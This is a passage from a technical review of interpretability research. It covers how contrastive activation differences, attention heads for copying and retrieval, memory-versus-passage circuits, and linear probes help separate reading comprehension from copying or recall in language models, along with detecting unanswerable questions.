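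Here Fᵢ is the signal from the original word, Aᵢ is the signal from its replacement, and oᵢ is +1 or −1, chosen so that all differences point the same way. A one-sided contrast compares a passage that contains the answer with one that doesn't. A pairwise contrast compares passages with different answers, such as one in which Ines arrives at six and one in which she arrives at seven. The direction from this pair concerns which hour she arrived rather than whether the text gives an hour.

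The two sentences are identical up to the pronoun, so Drechsel and Herbold had to include "he" or "she" in the input to get any difference in activations. Gradients, which measure how the model's error on a given word would change if its activations changed slightly, do not have this restriction.

Across ten models and 15 tasks, mean differences of activations were the best at detecting a property, but mean differences of activation gradients had roughly twice the effect on the output when the experimenters selected a suitable layer. So the vector that best detects a property isn't necessarily the best one for changing the model's behaviour. Some methods performed close to chance in detecting one-sided properties, including on a task that contrasts a key's value with some other value. That task is probably more like finding an answer in a passage than the tasks on gender or language are.

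Sparse features offer a reading with more parts. The experimenter passes each activation through the autoencoder and compares the values of every feature j between the two groups:

gⱼ = (mean of zⱼ⁺ − mean of zⱼ⁻) / sⱼ

The divisor sⱼ is the feature's pooled standard deviation, so a high score means the difference is large relative to the feature's ordinary variation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) rank features this way in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* A feature can still rank at the top because it responds to a word that merely accompanies the property. *CE-Bench* (2025) takes the largest absolute difference between two contrasting stories without dividing by sⱼ, which favours features with large values.

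Passing the difference vector itself through the autoencoder saves a step but gives misleading results, as Mayne and colleagues show. The encoder's offsets b₁ suit whole activations. Subtraction removes everything the two activations have in common, so the offsets dominate. For a vector meant to capture willingness to accept correction, four of the five most active features were also among the top five for a vector of zeros, and the most active feature had nearly the same value for both (95 against 89).

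Negative values are also a problem. About half of the features active on the prompts were more active on the negative side, and an autoencoder that allows only positive values can't represent the resulting negative differences. Mayne and colleagues propose encoding each activation first and then subtracting the features. This solves both problems but introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one.

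### Reading a difference as words

A difference vector can also be turned into a list of words. A model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix, the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to activations from earlier layers. Tuomi applies it to a difference:

1. Run the model on two closely matched prompts and record the activations at the same position in every layer.
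2. Subtract one activation from the other at each layer.
3. Multiply each difference by the unembedding matrix.
4. Read the highest-scoring tokens, which belong to the first prompt, and the lowest-scoring ones, which belong to the second.

The method requires no training. Tuomi's main example compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was". Phi-2 continues the first with "too spicy for the child" and the second with "shivering in the snow", so it distinguishes the two. Yet in the middle layers, the logit lens gives function words such as "not", "made" and "more" for both prompts. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's removes these shared words. From layer 8 on, hot minus cold gives "crispy", "delicious" and "flavor", and in later layers cold minus hot gives "grooming" and "breeds".

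Even this small contrast involves several properties. Tuomi built separate directions for edibility, being a pet and temperature, and the difference between the activations had a sizeable component along each. Moving the cold-dog activation at layer 20 along the edibility direction raised food's share of the combined probability of food and animal words to just 3%. Moving it away from "pet" gave 1%, and doing both gave 98%. The edibility and pet directions need not interact in any special way to produce this result. Probabilities barely change near zero, so two shifts that each have little effect alone can together switch the prediction from animal to food words. Temperature had no effect on the model's predictions, even though it was clearly part of the difference.

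Reading the difference at every position showed where the distinction arose. In Phi-2, the layer 4 multi-layer perceptron added "fried" at the word "dog", and one attention head in layer 5 moved food content from "dog" to "was". Patching supported this route.

Tuomi repeated the comparison on Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Food words appeared at "was" in all three models, starting at layers 5, 14 and 12. At "dog" they appeared only in Phi-2, and the highest-ranked food word was 17th in Pythia and 60th in Qwen. Averaging the contrasts with cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs improved these ranks to 3rd and 20th. A probe fitted to ordinary food and animal nouns classified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with at least 99% probability in every model, so a word's absence from the list is not evidence that the activation lacks the information.

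The words in the list are also unstable. Five versions of a smaller Pythia model, differing only in random starting values, produced ten-token lists that overlapped by 8% on average. All five still favoured the right concept over its opposite on each of four contrasts. The list is therefore good for identifying the axis of a difference, such as food against animal, but not for determining its exact content.

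In one of Tuomi's comparisons, Phi-2 was about equally certain of the height of Mount Cook, a real mountain, and of Mount Silverhorn, an invented one. The difference between the two activations still gave "volcano" and "climbers" for the real mountain and only plausible numbers for the invented one, so it contained more than a difference in certainty.

The method detects only content that aligns with the vocabulary. Tuomi chose the most illustrative of several hundred readings to publish, judged by eye whether a list made sense, and patched the hot-dog example only in Phi-2. The prompts are at most a few sentences long, and none includes a question about a passage. *Contrastive Projection* is good evidence that subtraction can reveal content that does not appear in single readings, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen in a reading-comprehension experiment.

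### Fact and foil

According to Tuomi, the idea that an explanation depends on the alternative goes back to Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) and a 1990 essay by Peter Lipton. On this account, to explain an event is to explain why it happened rather than some other event. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil. "Why did the model answer six rather than seven?" and "Why did it answer six rather than decline to answer?" have different answers, although the fact is the same.

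Researchers first applied the idea to text models on the output side. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) starts from the weights w that a classifier uses to score each label. The direction u = w_fact − w_foil contains everything that separates the chosen label from the alternative, so the method projects the activation onto u and discards the rest. In one test, a RoBERTa model judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Shared vocabulary strongly affected the choice of "follows" over "neither" (0.433 on a scale that runs to 1) but barely affected the choice of "follows" over "contradicts" (0.006), a difference that an explanation without a foil would have hidden.

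*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* extended the approach from a few labels to a whole vocabulary. One of its measures erases an input word and records how much this lowers the score of the predicted word relative to an alternative word, the foil. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", the word "dog" raises the score of "barking" relative to "crying", and "stop" raises it relative to "walking". Non-contrastive explanations often highlighted only the word immediately before the prediction. On sentence pairs with known grammatical evidence, the contrastive scores generally agreed better with that evidence, in both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

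An output contrast takes one activation and subtracts one word's weights from another's, giving a · (w_six − w_seven). An input contrast subtracts one activation from another, and projecting the difference onto one word gives (a⁺ − a⁻) · w_six. In both, the foil determines what remains after the subtraction.

### From a difference to a representation

Experiments with contrastive inputs rely on a short argument, which papers seldom spell out:

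1. The two inputs differ only in X, here whether the text supplies the answer.
2. The activations differ.
3. Therefore the difference between the activations represents X.

The first premise is never strictly true. Adding an answer to a text always changes its words, so the experimenter can at best make the other changes vary from pair to pair. X may also be less definite than it seems, because it depends on the foil. Deleting the sentence about Ines, making it vague, and replacing the hour with a wrong one each yield a different vector.

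The second premise is too easily met. Changing one word alters the activations at that word and usually at most later positions, whatever the word means, so the existence of a difference is uninformative. Its size also means little without a comparison, such as the difference between two passages that both lack the answer. A difference of zero can mislead too, because it may come from reading a token before the change or from averaging over pairs whose differences point in opposite directions.

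Even if both premises held, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A model given the same input computes the same activations, so if the inputs differed only in X, then X must have caused the difference in activations. But X can cause a difference that doesn't represent X. If the answer makes the model more certain of its next word, and the vector records only that certainty, then the vector contains nothing about Ines. The same vector would appear when the model was certain for another reason, such as completing a familiar proverb or a sum it had memorised.

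## Copying from the passage and recall from memory

A model can answer correctly and with high confidence without the comprehension that the experimenter wants to test. It can copy the answer's words from the passage, or recall the answer from training without using the passage. Both routes affect the model's activations. Researchers have traced parts of each route to particular attention heads, layers and features, so an experimenter who finds a difference between two runs can check whether it comes from those components.

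### Copying one token at a time

The best-understood copying mechanism is induction, which Elhage and colleagues described in small models in 2021. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the word "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", in a text where the word has appeared once and a second "w" has just appeared.

1. At the first occurrence, an attention head in an early layer added to each position a record of the token before it. The activation at "ax" therefore contains the information that "w" came just before.
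2. At the second "w", an induction head in a later layer attends most strongly to the earlier position whose record matches the current token. This is the position of "ax".
3. The head raises the probability that "ax" comes next.
4. After the model has produced "ax", the same steps lead to "wing".

None of this depends on knowing what a waxwing is, and it works equally well on random characters. But it is not enough for version B of the museum passage, in which the museum closes at five and Ines arrives "some time after it closed, at six". If the model begins its answer with "Ines arrived at", matching on the single token "at" leaves both hours as candidates, since "at" comes before both "five" and "six" in the passage. Matching on two tokens doesn't help either, because "arrived at" never occurs in the passage.

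### Token copiers and concept copiers

Translation is also hard to explain by induction, since a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht and colleagues propose that models have a second kind of induction head, which copies the meaning of a whole word. The idea comes from research on human reading, in which one route converts letters to sounds and another leads directly to the word's meaning. A patient with a brain injury, described by Marshall and Newcombe in 1966, read CANARY aloud as "parrot", reaching roughly the right meaning but not the letters.

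To find both kinds of head, Feucht and colleagues tested four open models with about seven to eight billion parameters each. A clean prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by a name several tokens long, then a new line, the same random string and the first token of the name. A corrupted prompt had different random tokens before the new line, which left no name to copy. The experimenters took one head's output at the last random token of the clean prompt, patched it into the same place in the corrupted prompt, and measured how much more probable the name's second token became:

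concept copying score = mean of [P(c₂ | patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted)]

The mean is over 1,024 names, and c₂ is the second token of each name. The patched position is just before the name, so a head that helps predict c₂ from there has probably carried over more than the next token. The token copying score replaces the name with random tokens and measures the probability of the first one.

Few heads scored highly on both measures. Across all heads, the two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", its token copiers attended to "window" and its concept copiers attended to the last token, "ane".

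The concept scores are very small. In Llama-2-7b, the top concept copier raised the probability of c₂ by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the next head's score was an order of magnitude lower. Scores this low are weak evidence of what any one head does, so the ablations matter more.

For the ablations, the model read a numbered list of ten words and then had to complete a second list. Depending on the task, the second list contained English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised forms or exact copies. One task used nonsense tokens instead of words. Feucht and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads of one kind by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated documents, and then tested the model on 1,024 prompts per task. Llama-2-7b gave this pattern:

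| Task | Concept copiers disabled | Token copiers disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | survives |
| Copying nonsense tokens | survives | fails |
| Copying English words | survives | survives |
| Capitalising English words | survives | survives |

Either route is enough to copy an English word, which is why the model can still do that task after either ablation. The separation is less clear in other models. Disabling concept copiers in OLMo-2-7b also impaired the copying of nonsense, and disabling token copiers in Pythia-6.9b also impaired translation. Even in Llama-2-7b, the contrast was weaker for single-token words, and the hour "six" is probably one.

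With 32 token copiers disabled, models asked to repeat a sentence paraphrased it instead. Llama-2-7b wrote "my comments on his lines" where the original had "my comments to his lines", and moved other phrases around. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a one-line expression that does the same job. Pythia-6.9b's paraphrase was less faithful, describing the comments as "in general, true", a claim missing from the original sentence.

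To test what concept copiers carry, Feucht and colleagues ran Llama-2-7b on a prompt that translates a word from Spanish into Italian, then patched the concept copiers' outputs into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. The effect was strongest with the top 80 heads. Patching a different set of heads, which carry information about the task, could change the output language without changing the meaning.

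A reworded answer therefore rules out token copying but not concept copying. If a model answers version B with "18:00" or the Spanish "a las seis", it hasn't repeated the token "six", but its concept copiers could have carried the word's meaning to the end of the prompt even if the model kept no record of who arrived. This weakens the analogy with human readers, who show memory for a text's propositions when they accept a reworded sentence in a recognition experiment. A model might produce a reworded answer by copying the meanings of single words. Such copying does not fully explain the paraphrases, however, because they rearranged whole clauses and mostly kept the sense. Some other part of the model must have contributed at least the grammar.

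### Retrieval heads

Induction heads are defined by the pattern they complete. Wu and colleagues (2024) looked instead for heads that copy from a long input, and called them retrieval heads. Their test hides a short statement, the needle, in a long and irrelevant document, then asks a question about it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, adapt their score to a single step of generation:

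S(h, t) = 1 if the token that head h attends to most at step t lies in the needle and is also the token the model produces; otherwise S(h, t) = 0

Averaging such scores over many examples gives a fixed list of each model's best retrieval heads. Lin and colleagues show that this list poorly predicts which heads are active at any one step. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads met the condition at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. Only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps were active at both. Across five models, this figure ranged from 28% to 51%.

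They then masked the heads that had just met the condition and let the model produce the token again. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list or at random. Other heads, including several from the fixed list, partly took over, but accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B still fell from 100% to zero at 20 masked heads per step. The comparison favours the heads chosen step by step, because they were selected after the experimenters saw which token the model produced. By definition, these heads were attending to the right word, while many heads on the fixed list were attending elsewhere at that moment.

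If an experimenter disables the retrieval heads on a published list and a difference between two runs persists, the difference may still involve copying.

Copying also affects the activation that experimenters most often read. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the final layer's activation at the last token, which heads were retrieving at that step. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of retrieving heads detected, was between 0.80 and 0.86 in all five models. A difference vector from this position may therefore record that the model is copying. The same activation correlated strongly (0.915) with retrieval two steps later, which they interpret as a sign of planning. A simpler explanation is that a model copying a phrase will usually still be copying it two tokens later.

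### Choosing a passage and copying a word

Retrieval heads copy a word from the input to the output, but something has to determine which part of the input it comes from. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They scored each head by the share of its attention that went to this document while the model wrote its response, and called the top scorers contextual heads. A head can score high without attending to the word that the model produces. Of the model's 672 heads, 37 scored above 0.1, mostly in the middle layers. Only five heads were in the top 20 for both contextual and retrieval scores.

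When the model answered correctly, the strongest contextual head put 29% of its attention on the relevant document and 12.5% on the irrelevant document that received the most. On questions that the model could answer only when the other 19 documents were absent, the head put 10.6% on the relevant document and 20.2% on the top irrelevant one.

Zhu and colleagues also changed these shares directly. When they increased the attention of the top 20 contextual heads to the relevant document, accuracy rose from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% the model achieved with that document alone. When they reduced it, accuracy fell to 32%, close to the 27.6% for prompts without the relevant document. This is good evidence that contextual heads help determine whether the model uses a document. But the experiment doesn't show how the model finds the relevant document, because the researchers directed the heads'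 attention to it. Without this intervention, the heads might respond to the meaning of the question or just to words that the question and the document share.

Contextual heads make it harder to interpret a comparison of passages with and without the answer. The two runs could differ because these heads shift their attention towards a relevant passage, before the model copies or works out anything.

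### Copying a name in the late layers

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending to Their Context*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested at what depth a model copies a name. They placed 100 names in five short templates, such as one that introduces Einstein as a friend and asks for the friend's name, and ran them through Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. One method let the model draw on the name only within a window of consecutive layers. The model never answered correctly when the window was in the first half of its layers. Copying depended mostly on two groups of layers, one around layer 20 and one near the end. Removing access to the name in either group also caused the most failures.

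A second method lets the final position attend to the name but stops the other words in the prompt from doing so. The model then had trouble repeating the name exactly. In almost half the cases it gave a different form for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the templates it often failed altogether, and once answered "Mouse" when the name was "Nobel". Letting the other words attend to the name in two early layers restored much of the lost accuracy.

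This fits the division between token and concept copying, since blocking the surrounding words mainly removed the exact tokens but preserved information about whom the prompt concerned. In a contrastive comparison, a difference that first appears at the final token around layer 20 of this model would coincide with the arrival of the copied name, so its depth alone would not suggest anything more sophisticated than copying. He and colleagues tested only one model, though, and the relevant layers could differ in others.

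The model must also have drawn on its training to produce "George", because the prompt contained "Orwell" but not the first name.

### One circuit for the passage, another for memory

In extractive question answering, the answer consists of words taken from a passage, but a model can also produce it from memory. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the circuit behind each route, meaning the set of components it depends on. They started with factual questions that models can answer from memory, such as where the Space Needle is, had another model write a passage for each one, and then altered the passages in two ways.

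In one set of inputs, a plausible but false answer replaced the true one in the passage. For example, the passage placed the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle. If the model answered "New York", it had taken the answer from the passage. In the other set, an unrelated token such as a dash replaced the answer. If the model still answered "Seattle", it had recalled the answer from memory.

For each component, Basu and colleagues patched its activation from a run with a different subject and answer into the original run, at the last position of the prompt. The score was one minus the probability of the original answer after patching, so a component scored highly if replacing it made that answer unlikely. They then combined the highest-scoring components until the score was high enough.

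About ten attention heads were enough to reach a score above 0.95 for answers from the passage, while answers from memory required more than 30 heads for a comparably high score. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) mattered for memory in all three models tested (Vicuna, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3). They mattered little for answers from the passage in Vicuna and Phi-3, but in Llama-3-8B one MLP reached a score of 0.9 by itself. The circuits for the two kinds of answers had few components in common.

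The experimenters could also make a model that was answering from memory answer from the passage instead. Strengthening its attention to the planted token did this on 92% of the questions, and disabling the main MLPs of the memory circuit did it on 68%. But these passages had unrelated tokens in place of the answer, so answering from the passage could mean answering with a dash. A model that does this is copying whatever token is in the answer's place, so the circuit for passages is better described as a circuit for extraction than for comprehension.

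The two sets of passages also differ in more than the route to the answer. One reads normally, while the other has an odd token where a reader expects a city. Some of the difference between the circuits could be a reaction to the damaged sentence. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since disabling the passage circuit also caused large drops in accuracy on ordinary, unaltered question sets.

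A few heads in the passage circuit attended almost exclusively to the answer's words, and one did so reliably enough that it could be used to identify the sentence an answer came from. Yet this head still attended to the planted token when the model answered from memory. Anyone comparing activations could therefore find that the head's output differs between a passage that supplies an answer and one that doesn't, even if the model didn't use the passage to respond.

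### Massive values in attention

*Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (Jin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to separate use of the passage from recall from memory. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can draw on, and it attends most strongly where the two match. In many recent models, a few entries of these vectors are far larger than the rest. Jin and colleagues call an entry massive if its size across the prompt exceeds five times the head's average. They trace these entries to rotary position encoding, a common way of representing each token's position.

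They replaced the massive entries with an average value while the model read the prompt, but not while it wrote its answer. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B, intact | Gemma 2 9B, disrupted | Llama 3 8B, intact | Llama 3 8B, disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a passkey in a long text | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judging film reviews | 94.7 | 1.8 | 95.4 | 11.0 |
| Mathematical word problems | 81.3 | 15.1 | 76.9 | 4.0 |
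| Facts about cities | 99.7 | 76.4 | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| Facts about art | 84.0 | 68.0 | 93.5 | 64.0 |
| Facts about celebrities | 92.5 | 82.0 | 95.0 | 73.0 |

Jin and colleagues classify the first three tasks as tests of understanding the context and the others as tests of retrieval from memory. Replacing small entries instead of massive ones changed no score by more than three points, so the damage is specific to replacing massive entries.

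The interpretation is less certain. A film review is either positive or negative, so a model that had merely stopped understanding reviews could still score about 50% by guessing. A score of 1.8% suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers. Llama 3 8B's output on the reviews also became highly repetitive after the disruption, which supports this reading. The disruption might simply do more harm to longer inputs, since the reviews and passkey texts are longer than the short, direct memory questions. Recall also suffered, with Llama 3 8B losing 29.5 points on art.

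Even if the division is real, it doesn't separate comprehension from copying. Passkey retrieval failed as completely as any other task, and it is pure copying, since it only requires finding a string in meaningless text and repeating it.

### Features for familiar names

Before a model can recall a fact about someone, it has to recognise the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found sparse autoencoder features that track whether it does. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. Then they recorded which features were active at the last token of each name and computed a separation score:

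s = (share of known names with the feature active) − (share of unknown names with the feature active)

They ranked each feature by its worst score across the four entity types, to avoid features that respond only to athletes or only to films. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best features were in the middle layers. The top feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top feature for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

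Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, while removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector, so these results are better evidence of what the features can do than of what they ordinarily do. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-entity direction suppresses attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt, which gives it a plausible role in recall.

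A contrastive comparison can pick up familiarity by accident. If a famous general arrives at six in one passage and an invented general does so in its partner, the difference will probably include these familiarity features. Ines appears in every version of the museum passages, so a response to her name should largely cancel. The features track whether the model could recall something about an entity, so they don't show where a particular answer came from. A model may be able to recall many facts about a battle but still take its date from the passage. Asking the question without the passage, or building the passage around invented facts, tests recall more directly.

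### A direction for reasoning and memory

If a model has separate mechanisms for recall and reasoning, some part of it might control the balance between them. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, claim to have found this control in four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They used difference in means, subtracting the mean activation on memory questions from the mean on reasoning questions, at the last token of each question and at every layer, to get the direction r.

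The questions came from existing tests and were split into a memory group and a reasoning group. GPT-4o rated each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), with the groups divided at 0.5. Two sets of math word problems, GSM8K and its multilingual version MGSM, were added to the reasoning group. PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities, and the humanities questions from a Chinese exam were added to the memory group.

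The direction separated the two groups in every model. In LLaMA3-8B, questions' positions along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings. Programming problems, which plausibly need both abilities, fell near the boundary.

Hong and colleagues changed the balance by adding a multiple of r to the activations, positive for reasoning questions and negative for memory questions. They chose the multiples using separate validation questions. Accuracy improved in 22 of 24 combinations of model and test and stayed the same in the other two, but the change was less than three percentage points in 14 of the 24. The largest gain was from 29.2% to 44.7%, for Gemma2-9B on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions.

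A more specific test used GSM-Symbolic, which varies the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on these variants than on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could solve some of its problems from memory. Because the two sets contain the same kinds of problem, this is the best evidence that the direction is related to the difference between reasoning and recall. A much weaker test used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that the model had answered wrongly and on which the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. The intervention raised accuracy from 0 to 21%, but accuracy could not have fallen, because the experimenters had selected only wrong answers.

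The main difficulty is that the two groups of questions differ in many ways besides the ability they require. Word problems contain numbers, tell small stories and ask for a quantity, while PopQA questions are short and ask for a name or other fact. A direction that separated arithmetic from trivia would therefore separate the groups as well as one that tracked the required ability. GPT-4o's ratings would also correlate with it, because GPT-4o's input contains the same numbers and phrasing.

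Hong and colleagues reply that one direction works across formats, subjects and languages, so it can't depend on superficial vocabulary. This counts against an explanation based on particular English words, but the confound remains, since a word problem in German still contains numbers and asks for a quantity. Their comparisons within MMLU-Pro, in which reasoning questions from physics and history fall on the same side, are more convincing. A stronger design would pair questions on the same facts, one asking for a memorised quantity and the other for a result the model has to derive from it.

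The direction r has a further limitation for reading comprehension, because it contrasts reasoning with memory and an answer taken from the passage doesn't clearly belong to either. Version A of the museum passage requires adding an hour to five, so it might fall on the reasoning side. Version B requires almost no calculation, but the model can't have memorised Ines's arrival, so a low position along r would not show that it had recalled anything.

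### How much comprehension extraction needs

Version B states the answer outright, but extracting it still requires some comprehension. The passage gives two times, and to answer "six", a model has to connect "six" with Ines's arrival and "five" with the museum's closing. The wording makes this slightly harder, because "some time after it closed, at six" could mean that the museum closed at six. Ruling that out takes a small inference from the first sentence, which gives the closing time as five.

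Copying involves choosing a word and carrying it to the output. The heads and layers described above mostly explain the carrying. Whether choosing requires comprehension depends on how the model chooses. It might store the fact that Ines arrived at six, or it might take the last hour mentioned, or the hour in the same sentence as her name. All three methods give the right answer for version B. The name-copying experiments by He and colleagues come closest to examining the choice, since they show that exact copying often depends on information from the name that the model stores at the surrounding words. But they don't show that the model stores relations there, such as who arrived when.

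A model that reliably makes the right connection meets part of the operational definition of comprehension. Its answer would stay the same after rewording and would change if Ines arrived at seven instead. In Kintsch and van Dijk's terms, it would have at least one proposition of the textbase. It might still be unable to tell whether Ines could have bought a ticket at the desk, which would require a situation model.

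The difference between versions B and D may therefore reflect more than copying, so not all of it should be discarded. Version D lacks both the word "six" and the connection to the arrival, whereas version E lacks only the connection. A difference between B and E that recurred with other people and hours, wherever the hour appeared in the sentence, would more likely reflect the connection itself.

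## Passages that contain the answer and passages that do not

Versions B and E of the museum passage are one hand-made pair. Research on answerability has produced thousands of comparable cases, because developers want models to stop answering when a text gives no basis for an answer. A question is answerable from a passage if the passage contains all the information needed to work out the complete answer. The question about the hour Ines arrived is answerable from versions A, B and C but not from D or E.

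The definition does not settle every case. A strict annotator might reject version A because it relies on the museum's usual closing time. A passage can also answer only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines such cases, in which a good reply answers some parts and declines others. If the question were "When did Ines arrive, and with whom?", version B would answer the first half and version E, which mentions six friends, would answer the second. Most experiments on activations use a yes-or-no label, so a passage that answers half of the question is labeled as lacking the answer.

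Models often answer even when the supplied documents lack the answer. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. Individual models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose documents were insufficient.

### How datasets take the answer away

An experimenter can delete the text that contains the answer, replace it with other text, or keep the passage and change the question. Annotators for SQuAD 2.0, a widely used dataset from 2018, took the third approach and wrote questions that seem to fit a Wikipedia passage but that the passage doesn't answer. For example, one passage says that Norman architecture in England came after the Anglo-Saxon period and before Early Gothic, and the unanswerable question is what came after Early Gothic.

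Other datasets change the passage. Natural Questions pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia paragraphs. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made unanswerable cases from it by pairing each question with the paragraph closest to it in meaning from the same article, excluding the one that annotators had marked as answering it. They did much the same with MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. NeoQA's questions concern invented news events, and some come with a set of articles from which a necessary one has been removed.

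Each method leaves surface cues. Chen and colleagues measured how often a single cue ranks the answerable member of a pair above the unanswerable one:

| How the answer disappears | Dataset | Cue | Score (chance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | SQuAD 2.0 | share of the question's words in the passage | 0.993 |
| Question written to fit the passage | SQuAD 2.0 | share of the question's words in the passage | 0.573 |
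| Question written to fit the passage | SQuAD 2.0 | wording of the question alone | 0.607 |
| Passage replaced | HotpotQA | lowest coverage of the question's distinctive words by any passage | 0.941 |
| Passage replaced | MuSiQue | wording of the passages alone | 0.759 |
| Passage deleted | NeoQA | number of passages | 0.563 |

The low score for deletion is specific to NeoQA, where the sets already range from one to 120 passages. If every set had started with the same number of passages, deleting one would have completely revealed the label. Some cues are also hard to hide. When Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides of each HotpotQA pair, the score for word coverage fell to 0.510, but a classifier given only the passages still scored 0.743. *SURE-RAG* (2026) names answer style and traces of the retrieval process as other possible shortcuts.

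### The 2023 experiments on hidden states

Slobodkin and colleagues asked whether a model that invents an answer still represents the question as unanswerable. They tested three older models, Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, which have 11 to 30 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they recorded the last layer's activation at the first token of the reply to 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, then trained a linear classifier on these activations to predict whether a question was answerable.

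The models rarely abstained when the prompt didn't mention that they could. Their F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions, based on whether they tried to answer, ranged from 5.7 to 46.3 out of 100, while the classifiers scored between 75.5 and 90.4. Telling the models that a question might be unanswerable raised their scores to between 54.1 and 92.3, but the classifiers' scores hardly changed in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

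As a baseline, Slobodkin and colleagues trained classifiers on the embedding layer, where each vector depends only on its own token. These scored 48.4 at most. The comparison shows that information about answerability reached the last layer from elsewhere in the prompt. It reveals little about what kind of information this was, because the embedding of a single token can't reflect even crude word overlap between the question and the passage.

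Classifiers trained on one dataset lost accuracy on the other two but stayed well above this baseline. Slobodkin and colleagues conclude that the classifiers largely detect an abstract property rather than features specific to one dataset. The result is reasonable evidence that the classifiers don't rely mainly on features such as topic or length. But in both Natural Questions and MuSiQue, replacing paragraphs is what removes the answer, so a classifier that detects a weaker match between question and passage could also transfer between them.

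### A direction selected by its effect on the reply

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* replaced the trained classifier with a difference in means. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, and four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, MuSiQue and RepLiQA. RepLiQA consists of documents that people wrote for the dataset and that do not appear on the web, so a model can't have learned their contents in training. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The method has five steps:

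1. Run the model on 1,200 questions from one dataset, half of them answerable.
2. At every layer, and at each of the few formatting tokens between the question and the reply, subtract the mean activation on answerable questions from the mean on unanswerable ones. The resulting direction points towards unanswerability, the reverse of v as defined earlier.
3. Add each candidate direction to the model's activations on a separate set of validation questions, and measure how likely the model becomes to begin its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable".
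4. Keep the candidate with the largest effect.
5. Project the activation for a new question onto this direction, and classify the question as unanswerable if the result exceeds a threshold.

The score in step 3 is the average log-odds of the abstaining token:

ψ = (1/K) Σ log [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

Here K is the number of validation questions and pᵢ is the probability of "un" on question i with the candidate added. The best candidates came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma.

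The direction had an average F1 score of 83.7 in Llama and 82.4 in Gemma on the dataset it came from, below a trained classifier's 86.5 and 87.8. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2% for the classifier and 7.4% for the direction.

That comparison flatters the direction, because a method can detect unanswerable questions by rejecting nearly everything. The SQuAD direction caught 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions in Llama but accepted only 16.4% of the answerable ones. The opposite happened when the experimenters applied the MuSiQue direction to SQuAD, where it caught just 18.5% of the unanswerable questions. In both cases the threshold was wrong for the new dataset, and choosing it again on labelled examples from that dataset brought all these figures above 76%. These are Llama's F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, with a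 threshold chosen for each test dataset:

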